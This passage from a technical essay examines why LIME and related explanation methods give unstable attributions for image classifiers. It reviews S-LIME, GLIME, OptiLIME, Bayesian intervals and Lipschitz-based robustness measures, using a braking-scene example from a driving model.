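where d is the number of regions and ν the kernel width. The theorem covers the fit without the ridge penalty, and the formula leaves out numerical constants.

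The factor ε⁻² has the same effect as in the braking scene, where halving the error requires four times as many copies. The other factors make the guarantee useless at the default settings. With ν = 0.25, the exponential is e^64, or about 6 × 10²⁷. For an image with 60 regions, d⁷ contributes another factor of 2.8 × 10¹². If the user accepts an error of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula requires roughly 10⁴³ copies, while LIME draws 1,000.

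Garreau and Mardaoui acknowledge that their theorem controls the error poorly when there are many regions or the kernel is narrow. The number of copies it gives is sufficient, but can be far more than LIME needs. The exponential equals the eighth power of the ratio between the largest possible weight (1, for the original image) and the smallest (about 0.0003, for a fully covered one), but a real run almost never draws a copy with a weight near that minimum. In Garreau and Mardaoui's tests on simple models of handwritten digits, five runs with 1,000 copies each gave coefficients close to the predicted values.

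The theorem shows that two runs on the same image will eventually agree on the values. How soon they agree on a real network has to be measured.

### What repeated runs have shown

The most detailed account of repeated runs comes from tabular medical data. *S-LIME* tested LIME on a forest of 500 decision trees, trained on most of a 569-case dataset to classify tumours as benign or malignant from 30 measurements. LIME explained the same case 100 times, drawing 1,000 new artificial cases and listing the five most important measurements in each run. Only three measurements appeared consistently, and their order changed. The other two varied from run to run.

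A second experiment on the same data, with 20 runs, shows more clearly where the runs disagreed. The average Jaccard index was 0.61 for the top feature alone and 1.0 for the top two. All 20 runs must therefore have found the same leading pair but disagreed about which feature came first. A split of 15 runs to 5 would give this score. This is the same kind of noise in the order as with the pedestrian and the red light. The index fell again to 0.66 for the top four and 0.59 for the top five, because the runs picked different features.

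Explanations were less stable for larger inputs. *S-LIME* also explains a neural network that predicts sepsis from 600 features in hospital records, 25 measurements for each of 24 hours. For two patients, the index for the top five features was 0.26 and 0.18, so two runs typically shared one or two of the five. Neighbouring hours carry nearly the same information, which probably creates many near-ties.

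These figures don't transfer directly to street images. The experiments used a lasso to choose the five features, which the paper notes makes spurious choices more likely. LIME for images doesn't use a lasso by default. But picking the top five noisy coefficients is also a selection, and it fails in the same way when several candidates are close.

The main evidence for images comes from Tan and colleagues, who ran LIME on one photograph with two seeds and 16,384 copies each. The two explanations had a Jaccard index below 0.4. They then explained the output of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on 100 photographs from different ImageNet classes, using ten seeds per photograph. They fixed the seed of the algorithm that divides the image, so the regions stayed the same. With a kernel width of 0.25 and more than 2,000 copies, the lists of the top 20 regions still had an average overlap of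 only about 0.4.

A list of 20 regions is long for an image of this kind. If a photograph has 60 regions, two lists of 20 chosen at random would score about 0.2. With 40 regions they would score about 0.33, so 0.4 would be hardly better than chance. Part of the disagreement must come from regions that barely matter. But Tan and colleagues also found an R² close to zero, which near-ties between regions can't explain. A surrogate with an R² of zero predicts nearly the same output for every copy of the image, whatever the copy shows.

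### Which weights the diagnosis covers

Tan and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the weights. They give a copy with s regions covered the weight exp(−s/σ²), where σ is the kernel width. (They also print a version with s squared, but they calculate their numbers with plain s.) At σ = 0.25, each additional covered region divides the weight by e^16, or about nine million. A copy with 10 of 20 regions covered therefore has the weight of 10⁻⁷⁰ mentioned earlier. Copies with at most one region covered would have enough weight to matter, but with 20 regions LIME draws one only about twice in 100,000 samples.

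With weights this small, the ridge penalty dominates the fit and pushes the coefficients towards zero, which is why R² is near zero. Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) had already seen this effect in *OptiLIME* on a toy problem with one variable, where the default penalty flattened the surrogate at small kernel widths. They argue that LIME doesn't need the penalty, because ridge regression helps with noisy data and LIME's data have no measurement noise, since every output comes straight from the model.

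The weights can also make two runs disagree, whatever the penalty. Among 1,000 copies of an image with 20 regions, the least covered one usually has three or four regions covered. Its weight is nine million times that of any copy with one more region covered. The order of the coefficients therefore depends on that copy, or on a handful that tie for the fewest covered regions, and a different seed draws different copies. Adding copies reduces the disagreement very slowly, because nearly all the new ones have negligible weight.

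An experiment by Tan and colleagues separates the two effects. Removing only the penalty improved stability just a little, while removing only the weights improved it clearly at widths of 0.25 and 0.5. At widths of 1 and 5, neither change made much difference. This is unsurprising at 5, because most copies of an image with 40 regions then have similar weights, around 0.45. The results at the two narrow widths suggest that runs disagree there mainly because the weight is concentrated on a few copies, and that the penalty is mostly responsible for the tiny coefficients.

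Whether this applies to an ordinary LIME run depends on how the software measures distance. According to Garreau and Mardaoui, the LIME package uses the cosine distance by default, which lies between 0 and 1. *Low-level building blocks*, from the documentation for visualime, a separate version of LIME for images, gives the same distance and attributes the width of 0.25 to the original implementation. Tan and colleagues started from the official code but set the distance to Euclidean, which they describe as LIME's recommendation for images. SLDS-LMU's *LIME and Neighborhood*, an online textbook chapter, also attributes this recommendation to Ribeiro and colleagues.

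The Euclidean distance between two lists of ones and zeros is the square root of the number of places where they differ. For an image with 60 regions, this distance can reach 7.7, so a width of 0.25, which is moderate on a scale from 0 to 1, becomes extremely narrow. DEEL-AI's library of explanation methods uses Euclidean distance by default and sets the width to 45. DEEL-AI warns that a width unsuited to the size of the input makes all similarities close to 0. A width of 0.25 remains too narrow even with small changes to the formula. DIANNA's *Source code for lime_timeseries* takes the square root of the kernel, which would still give a weight of only about 10⁻³⁵ when half of 20 regions are covered.

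This problem does not arise with the default cosine distance. For an image with 20 regions, the weights vary so little that 1,000 copies carry about as much information as 890 equally weighted ones. The weights add up to roughly 500, so a penalty of 1 lowers each coefficient by less than 1%. Tan and colleagues' diagnosis is sound for the combination they tested, but the low overlap they found, 0.4, applies only to that combination. At LIME's default settings, ordinary sampling noise and near-ties remain the likelier causes of disagreement. An engineer who sees an R² near zero should check the distance measure and the width before drawing more copies.

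### Testing whether there are enough copies

The simplest remedy is a larger sample, and S-LIME is a way to decide how large. The method builds on the lasso, which brings features into the surrogate one at a time. At each step it adds the feature that correlates most strongly with the part of the output that the surrogate hasn't yet explained. S-LIME compares the two best candidates, whose correlations are c₁ and c₂, and estimates whether a fresh sample would put them in the same order. It accepts the leader only if

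c₁ − c₂ > z √(2v/n)

Here v is the variance that a single copy contributes to the difference, and z depends on the confidence the user wants, for instance 1.645 for 95%. The factor of 2 is there because the repeated run would have its own noise.

If the gap is too small, S-LIME calculates how many copies it needs. For example, if the gap reaches only z = 0.5 with 1,000 copies, the method needs 1,000 · (1.645/0.5)², or about 10,800. It then draws the missing copies and starts again.

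On the tumour data, with a limit of 10,000 artificial cases, the Jaccard index over 20 runs rose to 1.0 for each of the first four positions and 0.85 for the fifth. On the sepsis network, with a limit of 100,000, the index for the top three features was 1.0 for both patients, compared with 0.19 to 0.37 for plain LIME. For the top five features, it was 1.0 for one patient and 0.78 for the other.

S-LIME needs a limit on the number of copies because features can tie. It would keep generating more copies to decide between the pedestrian and the red light, and in nearly every run it would reach the limit with the order still undecided. *S-LIME* reports a mild case of this in the tumour data, where two measurements had almost equal influence and either could rank fifth. Reaching the limit is useful to a user because it identifies the features that the explanation can't rank.

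Using more copies takes more computing time. If a driving network takes 20 milliseconds per image, 1,000 copies take 20 seconds and 100,000 take over half an hour. That is practical for an assessor studying a single crash, but not for an engineer screening thousands of frames. S-LIME does not change the copies, the weights or the surrogate, so it reduces variance without changing the quantity that LIME estimates.

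Sampling is unnecessary when an image has few regions. Ten regions have only 1,024 combinations, about as many as LIME draws by default. Running the model on all of them removes the sampling noise, and the explanation would show the pedestrian and the red light as exactly equal. The 60 or so regions that quickshift usually produces have far too many combinations to run them all.

### Drawing the copies that count

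GLIME-Binomial, one of the methods that Tan and colleagues propose, replaces the weights with a different way of tossing the coins. The weight exp(−s/σ²) is a product with one factor, e^(−1/σ²), for each covered region. Drawing copies with fair coins and then weighting them therefore has the same effect, on average, as drawing them with biased coins and weighting them equally. Each region stays visible with probability

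1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²))

LIME and GLIME-Binomial would give the same coefficients with unlimited copies, but GLIME-Binomial makes much better use of a limited number because every copy has weight 1, so the penalty stays small in comparison.

Tan and colleagues support this with two theorems. For LIME with their weights, the number of copies that guarantees an error below ε grows as d⁹ · 2^(8d) · e^(8/σ²) / ε². For GLIME-Binomial, it grows as d⁵ · e^(4/σ²) / ε². They conclude that their method converges exponentially faster, but both formulas only give sufficient numbers of copies, so comparing them doesn't prove that LIME needs the larger number. At σ = 0.25, even the smaller number contains the factor 6 × 10²⁷. Their experiment is stronger evidence, because GLIME-Binomial gave stable explanations with 200 to 400 copies, while LIME stayed at an overlap of about 0.4 with more than 2,000.

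Even that result needs care. The formula for the coins gives the chance that a copy covers any particular region, which can be set beside the overlap that Tan and colleagues measured for the top 20 regions:

| Kernel width σ | Chance of covering a region | Overlap, 128 copies | Overlap, 1,024 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.00001% | 0.952 | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 0.596 | 0.772 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.533 | 0.725 |
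| 5 | 49% | 0.493 | 0.661 |

The near-perfect score in the first row is suspicious. With 60 regions and 1,024 copies, the chance that the method covers even one region in any copy is below 1%. If the experiment followed the formula, the network processed the same unaltered photograph 1,024 times, all regions received the same coefficient, and the software listed the top 20 in whatever order it uses for ties. That list would be the same for every seed and would contain no information about the network. The other rows are more meaningful and show moderate stability that improves with more copies.

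A very narrow kernel also estimates a quantity of doubtful use. In the limit, only the original image and the copies with a single region covered influence the fit, so each coefficient becomes the change in output when that region alone is covered. In the braking scene, the pedestrian would then score no higher than the tree, with or without an intercept. With an intercept, the pedestrian and the red light would both get zero, because covering either one alone leaves the output at 1. Without an intercept, as in the form Tan and colleagues write down, all four regions would get 1/4.

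For someone who already uses Euclidean distance with that width, GLIME-Binomial therefore reduces variance and leaves the estimated quantity unchanged. For someone who switches from the package's default settings, it also changes that quantity, because the cosine kernel gave the pedestrian 0.31. One could apply the same idea to the cosine weights by first drawing the number of covered regions in proportion to its total weight and then choosing which regions to cover. The gain would be small, because those weights waste only about a tenth of the copies.

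Another method in the same paper, GLIME-Gauss, adds random noise to the image instead of covering parts of it. Its overlap was between 0.865 and 0.915 at every width and every sample size from 128 to 1,024 copies, so it is clearly more stable than GLIME-Binomial at widths of 0.5 and above. It also needs no replacement colour. But it is stable because it estimates something easier, which is how the output responds to small random disturbances around the recorded image. Noise doesn't remove a cyclist from the road, so an engineer can't use this method to find out whether the car would have braked without the cyclist.

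Tan and colleagues also asked ten participants to rate, from 1 to 5, how well explanations of correct predictions matched their own understanding. LIME averaged 2.96 and GLIME 3.37. For wrong predictions, participants rated how much the explanation helped them see the error, and the averages were 2.33 for LIME and 3.42 for GLIME. The sample is small, and people can rate a tidier picture higher even if it doesn't reflect the network more accurately.

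### Choosing the kernel width

OptiLIME trades stability against fidelity. Visani and colleagues worked with tabular data, for which LIME draws artificial cases from a distribution based on the training data and weights them by their distance from the case it explains. A wide kernel steadies the coefficients by giving many cases substantial weight, while a narrow one raises R² by keeping the surrogate close to the case, where a smooth function looks almost straight.

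One study measured stability by running LIME repeatedly and computing two indices between 0 and 1. The first measures how consistently the runs select the same variables, and the second how consistently they give the same variable statistically equal coefficients. On a toy curve with one variable, the coefficient index rose steadily with the kernel width while R² fell.

The user of OptiLIME chooses a target for R², such as 0.9, and the method searches for the largest kernel width that still reaches it. Because R² changes a little from run to run, the method uses Bayesian optimisation, which can handle noisy results. It keeps a running estimate of how R² varies with kernel width and uses that estimate to choose the most promising width to try next. In the toy example it tried 20 random widths and then made 40 refinements, so one explanation took 60 runs of LIME. Much of this computation is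 avoidable because LIME draws its copies without regard to the kernel width. A user can run the model on the copies once, store the outputs and refit the explanation to them with each new width.

*S-LIME* correctly objects that this approach doesn't improve stability at any given width, so OptiLIME gains stability only by changing the quantity it estimates. In the braking scene, the pedestrian's coefficient is 0.31 at the default width and 0.50 with equal weights, and a method that chooses the width can report either.

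Visani and colleagues used OptiLIME, with a target of 0.9, to explain predictions for two people from a model that estimates the risk of death, using data on 79 features of 14,407 people. One more year of age raised the predicted risk by 3.56 points for a 65-year-old and by 0.79 points for a 49-year-old. OptiLIME had also chosen a somewhat wider kernel for the older person, so the difference between the two coefficients may reflect the change in kernel width as well as the effect of age.

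With images, narrowing the kernel can make the surrogate's fit worse. In the braking scene, the surrogate has an R² of 0.67 with equal weights but only 0.45 at the default width of 0.25. The argument about smooth curves fails here because regions are either on or off, so even the nearest copies differ from the original by a whole region at any kernel width. Widening the kernel in this scene improves both stability and fit, but no width reaches a target R² of 0.9.

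### Reporting intervals

An explainer can report the noise instead of trying to remove it. *S-LIME* cites a 2020 Bayesian framework for LIME by Slack, Hilgard, Singh and Lakkaraju, and describes its own test as a counterpart that doesn't require a prior. In Bayesian regression, the analyst starts with a prior, which is a distribution of plausible values for each coefficient, before running any copies. The outputs then narrow this distribution to give an interval that contains the coefficient with, say, 95% probability.

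In the braking scene with 1,000 copies, equal weights and a weak prior, the pedestrian and the red light would each get an interval of about 0.50 ± 0.03, so a reader would see that the explanation doesn't rank one above the other. The car and the tree would each get 0.00 ± 0.03, so their place in a top-five list would mean nothing.

Bayesian LIME needs no additional runs of the model, but the choice of prior matters when the data are weak. Ridge regression is the special case that uses a bell-shaped prior centred on zero and reports only the peak of the posterior distribution. If the sample weights are as small as in Tan and colleagues' setting, the model's outputs barely change the prior. Plain LIME then shows a ranking of tiny coefficients, whereas a Bayesian version with a fixed noise level would show intervals almost as wide as the prior, making it clear that the run provided little information.

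Two simpler methods give a similar result. An engineer can repeat the run with ten seeds and report the spread, which takes ten times the computation. The other method is a bootstrap, in which the engineer resamples the 1,000 recorded copies with replacement and refits the surrogate to each new sample. The bootstrap needs no further runs of the model and gives a reasonable estimate of the sampling noise, as long as the weight isn't concentrated on a few copies.

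These intervals cover only sampling noise. They don't reduce the variance and, apart from a slight pull towards the prior, they don't change the quantity that LIME estimates. An interval can therefore be very narrow around a coefficient that describes the model badly. With 100,000 copies, the pedestrian's interval shrinks to 0.500 ± 0.003, but the surrogate still predicts a braking probability of 1.25 for the full image.

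## Why nearly identical images can get different explanations

Even if an engineer samples enough perturbed copies of one camera frame that every rerun gives the same coefficients, the next frame may still get a different explanation. Either the model now relies on something else, or the explainer responded to a change in the image that didn't affect the model. The local Lipschitz estimate, the usual measure of input stability, can't distinguish these cases. For methods that sample at random, it also includes variation between random seeds.

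### Change in the explanation per unit of change in the image

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed the local Lipschitz estimate in 2018. With Φ(f, x) again standing for the list of attributions, it is

L(x) = max ‖Φ(f, x) − Φ(f, y)‖ / ‖x − y‖, over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ ε

For each image y in a small ball around x, the formula divides the distance between the two explanations by the distance between the two images, and L(x) is the largest such ratio. If changing the image by 0.05 moves the explanation by 0.4, the ratio is 8. The name comes from calculus, where a function is Lipschitz if a single constant limits how steeply it can change anywhere. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use a local version because very different images, such as a motorway and a car park, need not get similar explanations. Sarpong and Commey list the global condition as an axiom and note that it is stricter than continuity,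 which rules out jumps but allows any steepness. They add that raw gradients satisfy neither condition in practice.

Max-sensitivity, as Yeh and colleagues define it, does not divide the change in the explanation by the distance between the inputs, but later papers use the name inconsistently. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that read documents, also leaves the change undivided. *FRInGe* (2026), which proposes a variant of Integrated Gradients, divides the change by the distance but still calls the result max-sensitivity.

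*FRInGe* also rescales every explanation to length 1 before comparing them. Without that step, a method whose attributions are ten times as large gets a score ten times as high. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola don't describe any rescaling, although they use the measure to compare methods. But rescaling can mislead when no region in an image matters. LIME's coefficients are then just noise around zero, and stretching them to length 1 makes this noise look like a full-sized explanation that changes completely from run to run.

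The distance between images is an even bigger problem for street scenes. A photograph of 720 by 1280 pixels has 2,764,800 colour values. Darkening all of them by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves the image by 0.01 · √2,764,800, or 16.6. A distant traffic light that covers 8 by 8 pixels and switches from pure red to pure green moves it by only about 11.3, so a barely visible darkening counts as a larger change than the signal that the car may go. The distance also depends on resolution. At half the width and height, the same darkening moves the image by 8.3, so the same change in the explanation gives twice the ratio. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accept that no particular value is ideal and only compare methods with one another.

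### What the 2018 study found

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola first tested LIME and SHAP on two classifiers of points in a plane. The explanations were stable for the linear classifier but varied considerably between neighbouring points for the two-layer neural network.

The researchers next tested standard tabular datasets, with a random forest as the opaque model and a radius ε of 0.1. LIME and SHAP are not differentiable as functions of the input, so the researchers could not follow a gradient to the worst neighbour and searched for it with Bayesian optimisation instead. They allowed 40 evaluations per input, compared with 200 for the other methods they tested later. A shorter search can underestimate the maximum instability but can't overestimate it, so the lower limit favoured LIME and SHAP and can't explain a bad score for either. On the Boston housing data, the search found pairs of almost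 identical cases with considerably different explanations.

Most features in COMPAS, a dataset on criminal defendants, are categories, which can't meaningfully be changed by small amounts. Each case was therefore compared only with nearby real cases from a test set of about 600.

LIME's default setting for tabular data, which sorts each numerical feature into bins before fitting the surrogate, may have inflated these scores. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024) point out in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* that two cases in the same bins get the same explanation, while two cases on either side of a bin's edge can get completely different ones, however close they are. With images, a shift in the boundary between regions can cause a similar jump.

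Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ran their image tests on a convolutional network and MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits. They added random noise to one digit and explained three noisy versions. The network's probability for the digit barely changed, but the explanations did, in some cases dramatically, as with LIME and occlusion. For each of 100 digits, they then searched for the small change to the image that most affected the explanation. Explanations from all seven methods changed substantially, and LIME's changed most. They attribute LIME's result to its sparse explanations, which consist of a few superpixels.

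Their best-known example is a photograph of a dog and a slightly altered copy. A ResNet classifier labelled both "bull mastiff", with probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307. A person can hardly tell the two photographs apart, but their explanations, which were plain gradient maps, look remarkably different. Searching for altered copies took too much computation to repeat over many images of this size, so the researchers did it for only a few. The pair shows that gradients in a large network can change abruptly where its output barely changes, but it isn't evidence about LIME or SHAP.

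### Seed noise divided by a tiny distance

In the braking scene, LIME with 1,000 copies and equal weights gives each of the four coefficients a standard error of 0.016, so two runs on the same image typically return explanations about 0.045 apart. The explanations differ by about the same amount if the engineer runs LIME once on the image and once on a neighbour so similar that all the model's outputs are the same. The ratio of this difference to the distance between the images is 0.45 if they are 0.1 apart and 45 if they are 0.001 apart, and it grows without limit as the images become more alike. Searching for the largest ratio inflates it further, because the search favours tiny distances and samples that happen to produce very different explanations.

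Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola don't mention seeds, so their scores for LIME may contain an unknown amount of this noise. Seed noise alone would also produce the contrast they found between the linear classifier and the neural network, because LIME's sampling noise comes from the surrogate's misfit, which is small for a nearly linear model. Occlusion and plain gradients have no random step, yet both gave very different explanations for nearly identical images, so some of the instability must be a real response to the input. How much of LIME's instability is real is unknown.

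An engineer can separate the two by running LIME with several seeds on each image. The spread among explanations of one image measures the noise. The distance between the average explanations of the two images measures the effect of the change, plus whatever noise is left in the averages. With K seeds per image, the expected squared distance between the averages is

(true distance)² + (V_x + V_y) / K

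where V_x and V_y are the variances of a single run on each image, summed over the regions. Subtracting the second term leaves an estimate of the true effect. In the braking scene each variance is about 0.001, so with ten seeds the noise alone would put the two averages about 0.014 apart. A distance of 0.5 is then clearly an effect of the image, while a distance of 0.02 may be nothing.

A design that takes less computation uses the same regions and the same coin tosses for both images. Any difference between the coefficients then comes only from the model's outputs. If the outputs match for every pair of corresponding copies, the explanations are identical, so if the explanations differ, the outputs must differ for at least one pair. This test covers only one set of coin tosses, so it is worth repeating with a few others.

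### When the model itself has changed

Suppose the braking scene darkens slightly and the model no longer detects the red light. The pedestrian is still visible, so the output for the full image stays at 1. But the model now brakes only when the pedestrian is visible, so its average output over all 16 combinations falls from 3/4 to 1/2. With equal weights, the pedestrian's coefficient rises from 1/2 to 2 (1 − 1/2) = 1, and the red light's falls from 1/2 to 2 (1/2 − 1/2) = 0. KernelSHAP's attributions change in the same way.

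The new explanation is correct, even though the local Lipschitz estimate penalizes LIME because the explanation moved by 0.71 after a change nobody would notice. Before the image was darkened, the car would have braked for the red light even without the pedestrian, and now it wouldn't. An engineer would want to know this. The output for the full image doesn't show it, but the recorded outputs do, because the model's answer dropped from 1 to 0 for the four combinations that show the red light without the pedestrian.

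Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should reflect changes like this in the model's behavior. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that it depends on the explanation's purpose. They imagine a classifier that relies on the object in the picture and, in some images, on background noise. Someone debugging the classifier may want to see the noise, but someone who wants to understand both the model and what it models should see only the features it uses consistently. They argue that an explanation for this second reader may have to be more stable than the model itself.

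The braking explanation can be smoothed by averaging it over slightly altered images. If the model misses the red light in half of them, the average gives the pedestrian 3/4 and the red light 1/4. This describes the neighbourhood fairly but is wrong for both the recorded frame and the darkened one. The average is therefore unsuitable for a crash investigator who wants to know what the car responded to in a particular frame. It might help a designer who wants to know which cues the model reliably uses, provided the spread is reported alongside it.

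Khan and colleagues also warn that stability can conflict with correctness, and they would rather change the model than the explainer. They argue that explanations would be more stable if the model's output varied more smoothly.

Another proposal is to withhold some explanations. In *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the data, such as overlapping classes, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of training data. In their experiments, feature-importance explanations were more stable where aleatoric uncertainty was low. They propose rejecting an explanation when epistemic uncertainty is high, on the grounds that a model without relevant data has little worth explaining. Where the data are ambiguous, they would instead show the nearest training example with a different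 label.

Zhu and colleagues' rule would keep a passenger from seeing a meaningless picture, but it could also hide a fault from an engineer. For example, if the training set contained few dark street scenes, the rule might reject the explanation that reveals the model missed the red light.

A reasonable objection to trusting LIME here is that the copies that revealed the fault are partly covered pictures, and a network can behave erratically on such pictures while remaining steady on real streets. In that case, the change in the explanation reflects a real change in the model's outputs, but not one that matters on the road. The engineer can check this with a more realistic test, such as a dark frame that contains a red light and no pedestrian.

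### A bound that tightens as the explanation becomes less local

There is a mathematical limit on how fast explanations from C-LIME, a variant of LIME, can change as the input changes. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) study this variant in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*. Almost all of C-LIME's settings differ from those of LIME for images. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input instead of switching regions off, then fits an ordinary linear regression to the outputs, without weights or a penalty. The paper compares C-LIME with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients at many noisy versions of the input.

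With unlimited samples, C-LIME and SmoothGrad give the same explanation. C-LIME's regression coefficient for a feature is the covariance between that feature and the output, divided by the feature's variance. For Gaussian noise, this covariance equals the variance times the average gradient (Stein's lemma). Dividing by the variance leaves the average gradient, which SmoothGrad computes.

Agarwal and colleagues then prove that both explanations are Lipschitz, with the constant

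G / (2σ)

where G is the largest gradient the model has anywhere. The proof relies on overlap. For two inputs that are close together compared with σ, the clouds of noisy samples cover nearly the same area, so the averages over them can't differ much. The number of features doesn't enter into the constant.

The constant 0.5 G/σ seems slightly too small. For f(x) = |x|, the gradient is −1 or 1, so G is 1. The average gradient rises from −1 to 1 around zero, and its slope at zero is 0.80/σ, which is more than 0.5/σ. A constant of 0.8 G/σ would be safe in general. The dependence on σ, which is the important part, stays the same.

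Doubling σ halves the bound, so an engineer can make the explanation as steady as desired by adding more noise. But the explanation then describes the model's average behaviour over a larger area. In the |x| example, the gradient at x = 0.1 is 1. The averaged gradient is also 1 with σ = 0.01, but with σ = 1 it is only 0.08, which shows almost nothing about how the function behaves at 0.1.

The guarantee also requires a bounded model gradient and continuous features, and it describes the average over all possible samples, not a single run. Agarwal and colleagues calculate how many samples a run needs to come close to that average. This number grows only logarithmically with the number of features for SmoothGrad, but at least linearly for C-LIME. For C-LIME, it also grows when σ becomes very small or very large.

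Agarwal and colleagues tested neural networks on a simulated dataset and on data about company bankruptcies and online purchases, with at most 15 features. They gave each test case ten neighbours at a typical distance of 0.1 per feature and recorded the largest difference between explanations. This difference fell towards zero as the number of samples grew, and SmoothGrad levelled off after about 200 samples. The neighbours were equally far away throughout, so most of the instability at small sample sizes must have been sampling noise. This supports the suspicion about the 2018 scores for LIME. The methods also settled faster with a smaller σ, which is the opposite of what the theoretical sample sizes suggest. The researchers attribute this mismatch to their worst-case analysis.

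None of this applies to LIME when it switches regions on or off, because C-LIME, like GLIME-Gauss, measures only how the output responds to noise.

### Smooth models and astute explainers

Khan and colleagues cover methods that do remove features. They define an explainer's astuteness as the probability that two inputs from the data, at most r apart, get explanations that differ by no more than λ times their distance:

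P( ‖Φ(x) − Φ(y)‖ ≤ λ ‖x − y‖, given ‖x − y‖ ≤ r )

An astuteness of 1 means that no pair breaks the limit. Astuteness is less strict than the local Lipschitz estimate, which depends on the single worst neighbour, and astuteness covers only inputs that can occur in the data. A model has the corresponding property if, for nearly all pairs of nearby inputs, its output changes by at most L times the distance between them.

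For SHAP with d features, a model with the constant L gives an astute explainer with

λ = 2 √d · L

A Shapley value is a weighted average of differences between the model's output with a feature and its output without it. If the input moves by a distance D, each output changes by at most L · D, so each attribution changes by at most 2L · D. Combining d attributions multiplies this bound by √d. For an image with 60 fixed regions, the explanation can therefore change up to 15.5 times as fast as the output. Methods that remove one feature at a time have the same λ. RISE averages the output over all the copies that show a feature, which halves λ, but the proof requires that the model's output never change faster than L.

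These results assume that the model is smooth on covered images as well as on real ones. Khan and colleagues state this condition for SHAP. They claim that removing one feature at a time requires no additional assumption, but that formula also includes the output for a covered image, so the attribution can still jump if the model is erratic on covered images. The darkened braking scene fails the condition because the model's output changes from 1 to 0 for some covered images, even though its output for the full image stays the same.

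Training a driving model to be smoother won't necessarily prevent such cases. A model that brakes for a distant red light and drives on green must change its output by 1 when the image changes by 11.3, so its L must be at least 0.088. The slight darkening changed the image by 16.6. With the same L, the output could then change by up to 1.47, more than the whole range from 0 to 1, so any limit loose enough for the traffic light also allows the darkening to reverse the decision.

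The experiments support the general link between smooth models and stable explanations. Khan and colleagues trained three versions of a four-layer network, with a strong constraint on its steepness, a weak one and none. The stronger the constraint, the smaller the λ at which the explainers reached an astuteness of 1. The predicted minimum also held for all 84 combinations of dataset, model and explainer, although the measured astuteness was often far higher. But these predictions used the median distance between training examples as r, so half of all pairs counted as neighbours, while two consecutive camera frames are much closer than that.

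The bounds are also a poor guide for choosing an explainer. RISE has the smallest λ in theory but was consistently the least astute in the tests. Whether LIME or SHAP was more astute depended on the model. Across four tabular datasets, LIME was more astute on all four with a neural network, but on only one with a logistic regression.

### Changes that someone has chosen

Searching for the worst neighbour resembles an adversarial attack, in which someone looks for the small change that does the most damage. Agarwal and colleagues cite *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2019) as a demonstration that very small changes to an input can drastically alter its explanation. Khan and colleagues class that paper with adversarial attacks.

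A deliberately chosen change to an image can alter the explanation far more than a random change of the same size. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so random noise can point in a huge number of directions. If the explanation reacts mainly to one of them, typical noise has only about 1/388 of its length in that direction, and a change aimed in that direction has roughly 400 times the effect. Ten random trials, the number used in *FRInGe*, will almost certainly miss that direction, so *FRInGe* describes its score as a sampled approximation, not a worst-case limit.

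The appropriate test depends on where the changes come from. Sensor noise, vibration and image compression are not chosen to affect the explanation, so the average change is more relevant than the maximum for everyday use. *DocXEval* defines both. The maximum matters when someone has an interest in the result. After a crash, a manufacturer could generate explanation maps for thirty nearly identical frames from the same second and submit the most favourable one, without altering any pixels. An assessor can prevent this by specifying the frame in advance or asking for all thirty maps.

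### Robustness scores that contradict one another

A low score on one measure of input stability is weak evidence of a low score on the others. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) lists several competing approaches, based on gradients, Lipschitz constants, adversarial attacks or changes in the ranking of features. One of them measures the smallest change to the input that makes the model misclassify it. The explanation method GreedyAS optimises this quantity, so it should be expected to score best on this measure, as *Rethinking Robustness* points out.

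*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison of these measures. It applies 17 explanation methods to image classifiers with three architectures, using ordinary photographs, retina scans and satellite images. Six of its 20 metrics concern robustness. Besides the local Lipschitz estimate and max-sensitivity, they include Continuity, which shifts the input sideways in steps and compares the explanations. The other three are relative stability metrics, which measure the change in the explanation relative to the change in the input, in the model's output or in its internal values.

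The table ranks six methods by stability on images, where 1 is the most stable. Expected Gradients is a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many starting images.

| Method | Local Lipschitz | Max-sensitivity | Continuity | Relative stability, three versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 1 | 13 | 11–12 |
| Expected Gradients | 9 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | 8 | 12 | 1 | 6 |
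| Occlusion | 15 | 14 | 2 | 7–8 |
| LIME | 16 | 16 | 4 | 17 |
| KernelSHAP | 17 | 17 | 5 | 16 |

The local Lipschitz estimate and max-sensitivity rank all 17 methods in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.94 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). The three versions of relative stability also agree almost perfectly. But the local Lipschitz estimate has a correlation of −0.04 with relative input stability and −0.24 with Continuity. Integrated Gradients is the most stable method by one standard metric and below average by another.

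Klein and colleagues conclude that a study should use many metrics and report how far they disagree, since an average hides the conflict. They also advise against LIME and KernelSHAP for complex, high-dimensional inputs, but their settings weaken that advice. Both methods ran with only ten copies per explanation, while LIME's default is 1,000. They also used a fixed grid of 16 by 16 pixel patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 196 such patches, and ten outputs can't determine 196 coefficients. The fixed grid rules out shifting boundaries as a cause, so much of the two methods' poor results on five of the six metrics is probably noise from the random seed.

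The measures are hard to check because nobody knows the correct explanation of a large network. *Meta-evaluating stability measures* (2024) notes that an earlier comparison of the local Lipschitz estimate with the measures from Yeh and colleagues produced no clear result. That would be expected if these measures usually rank methods in nearly the same order, as they did for Klein and colleagues.

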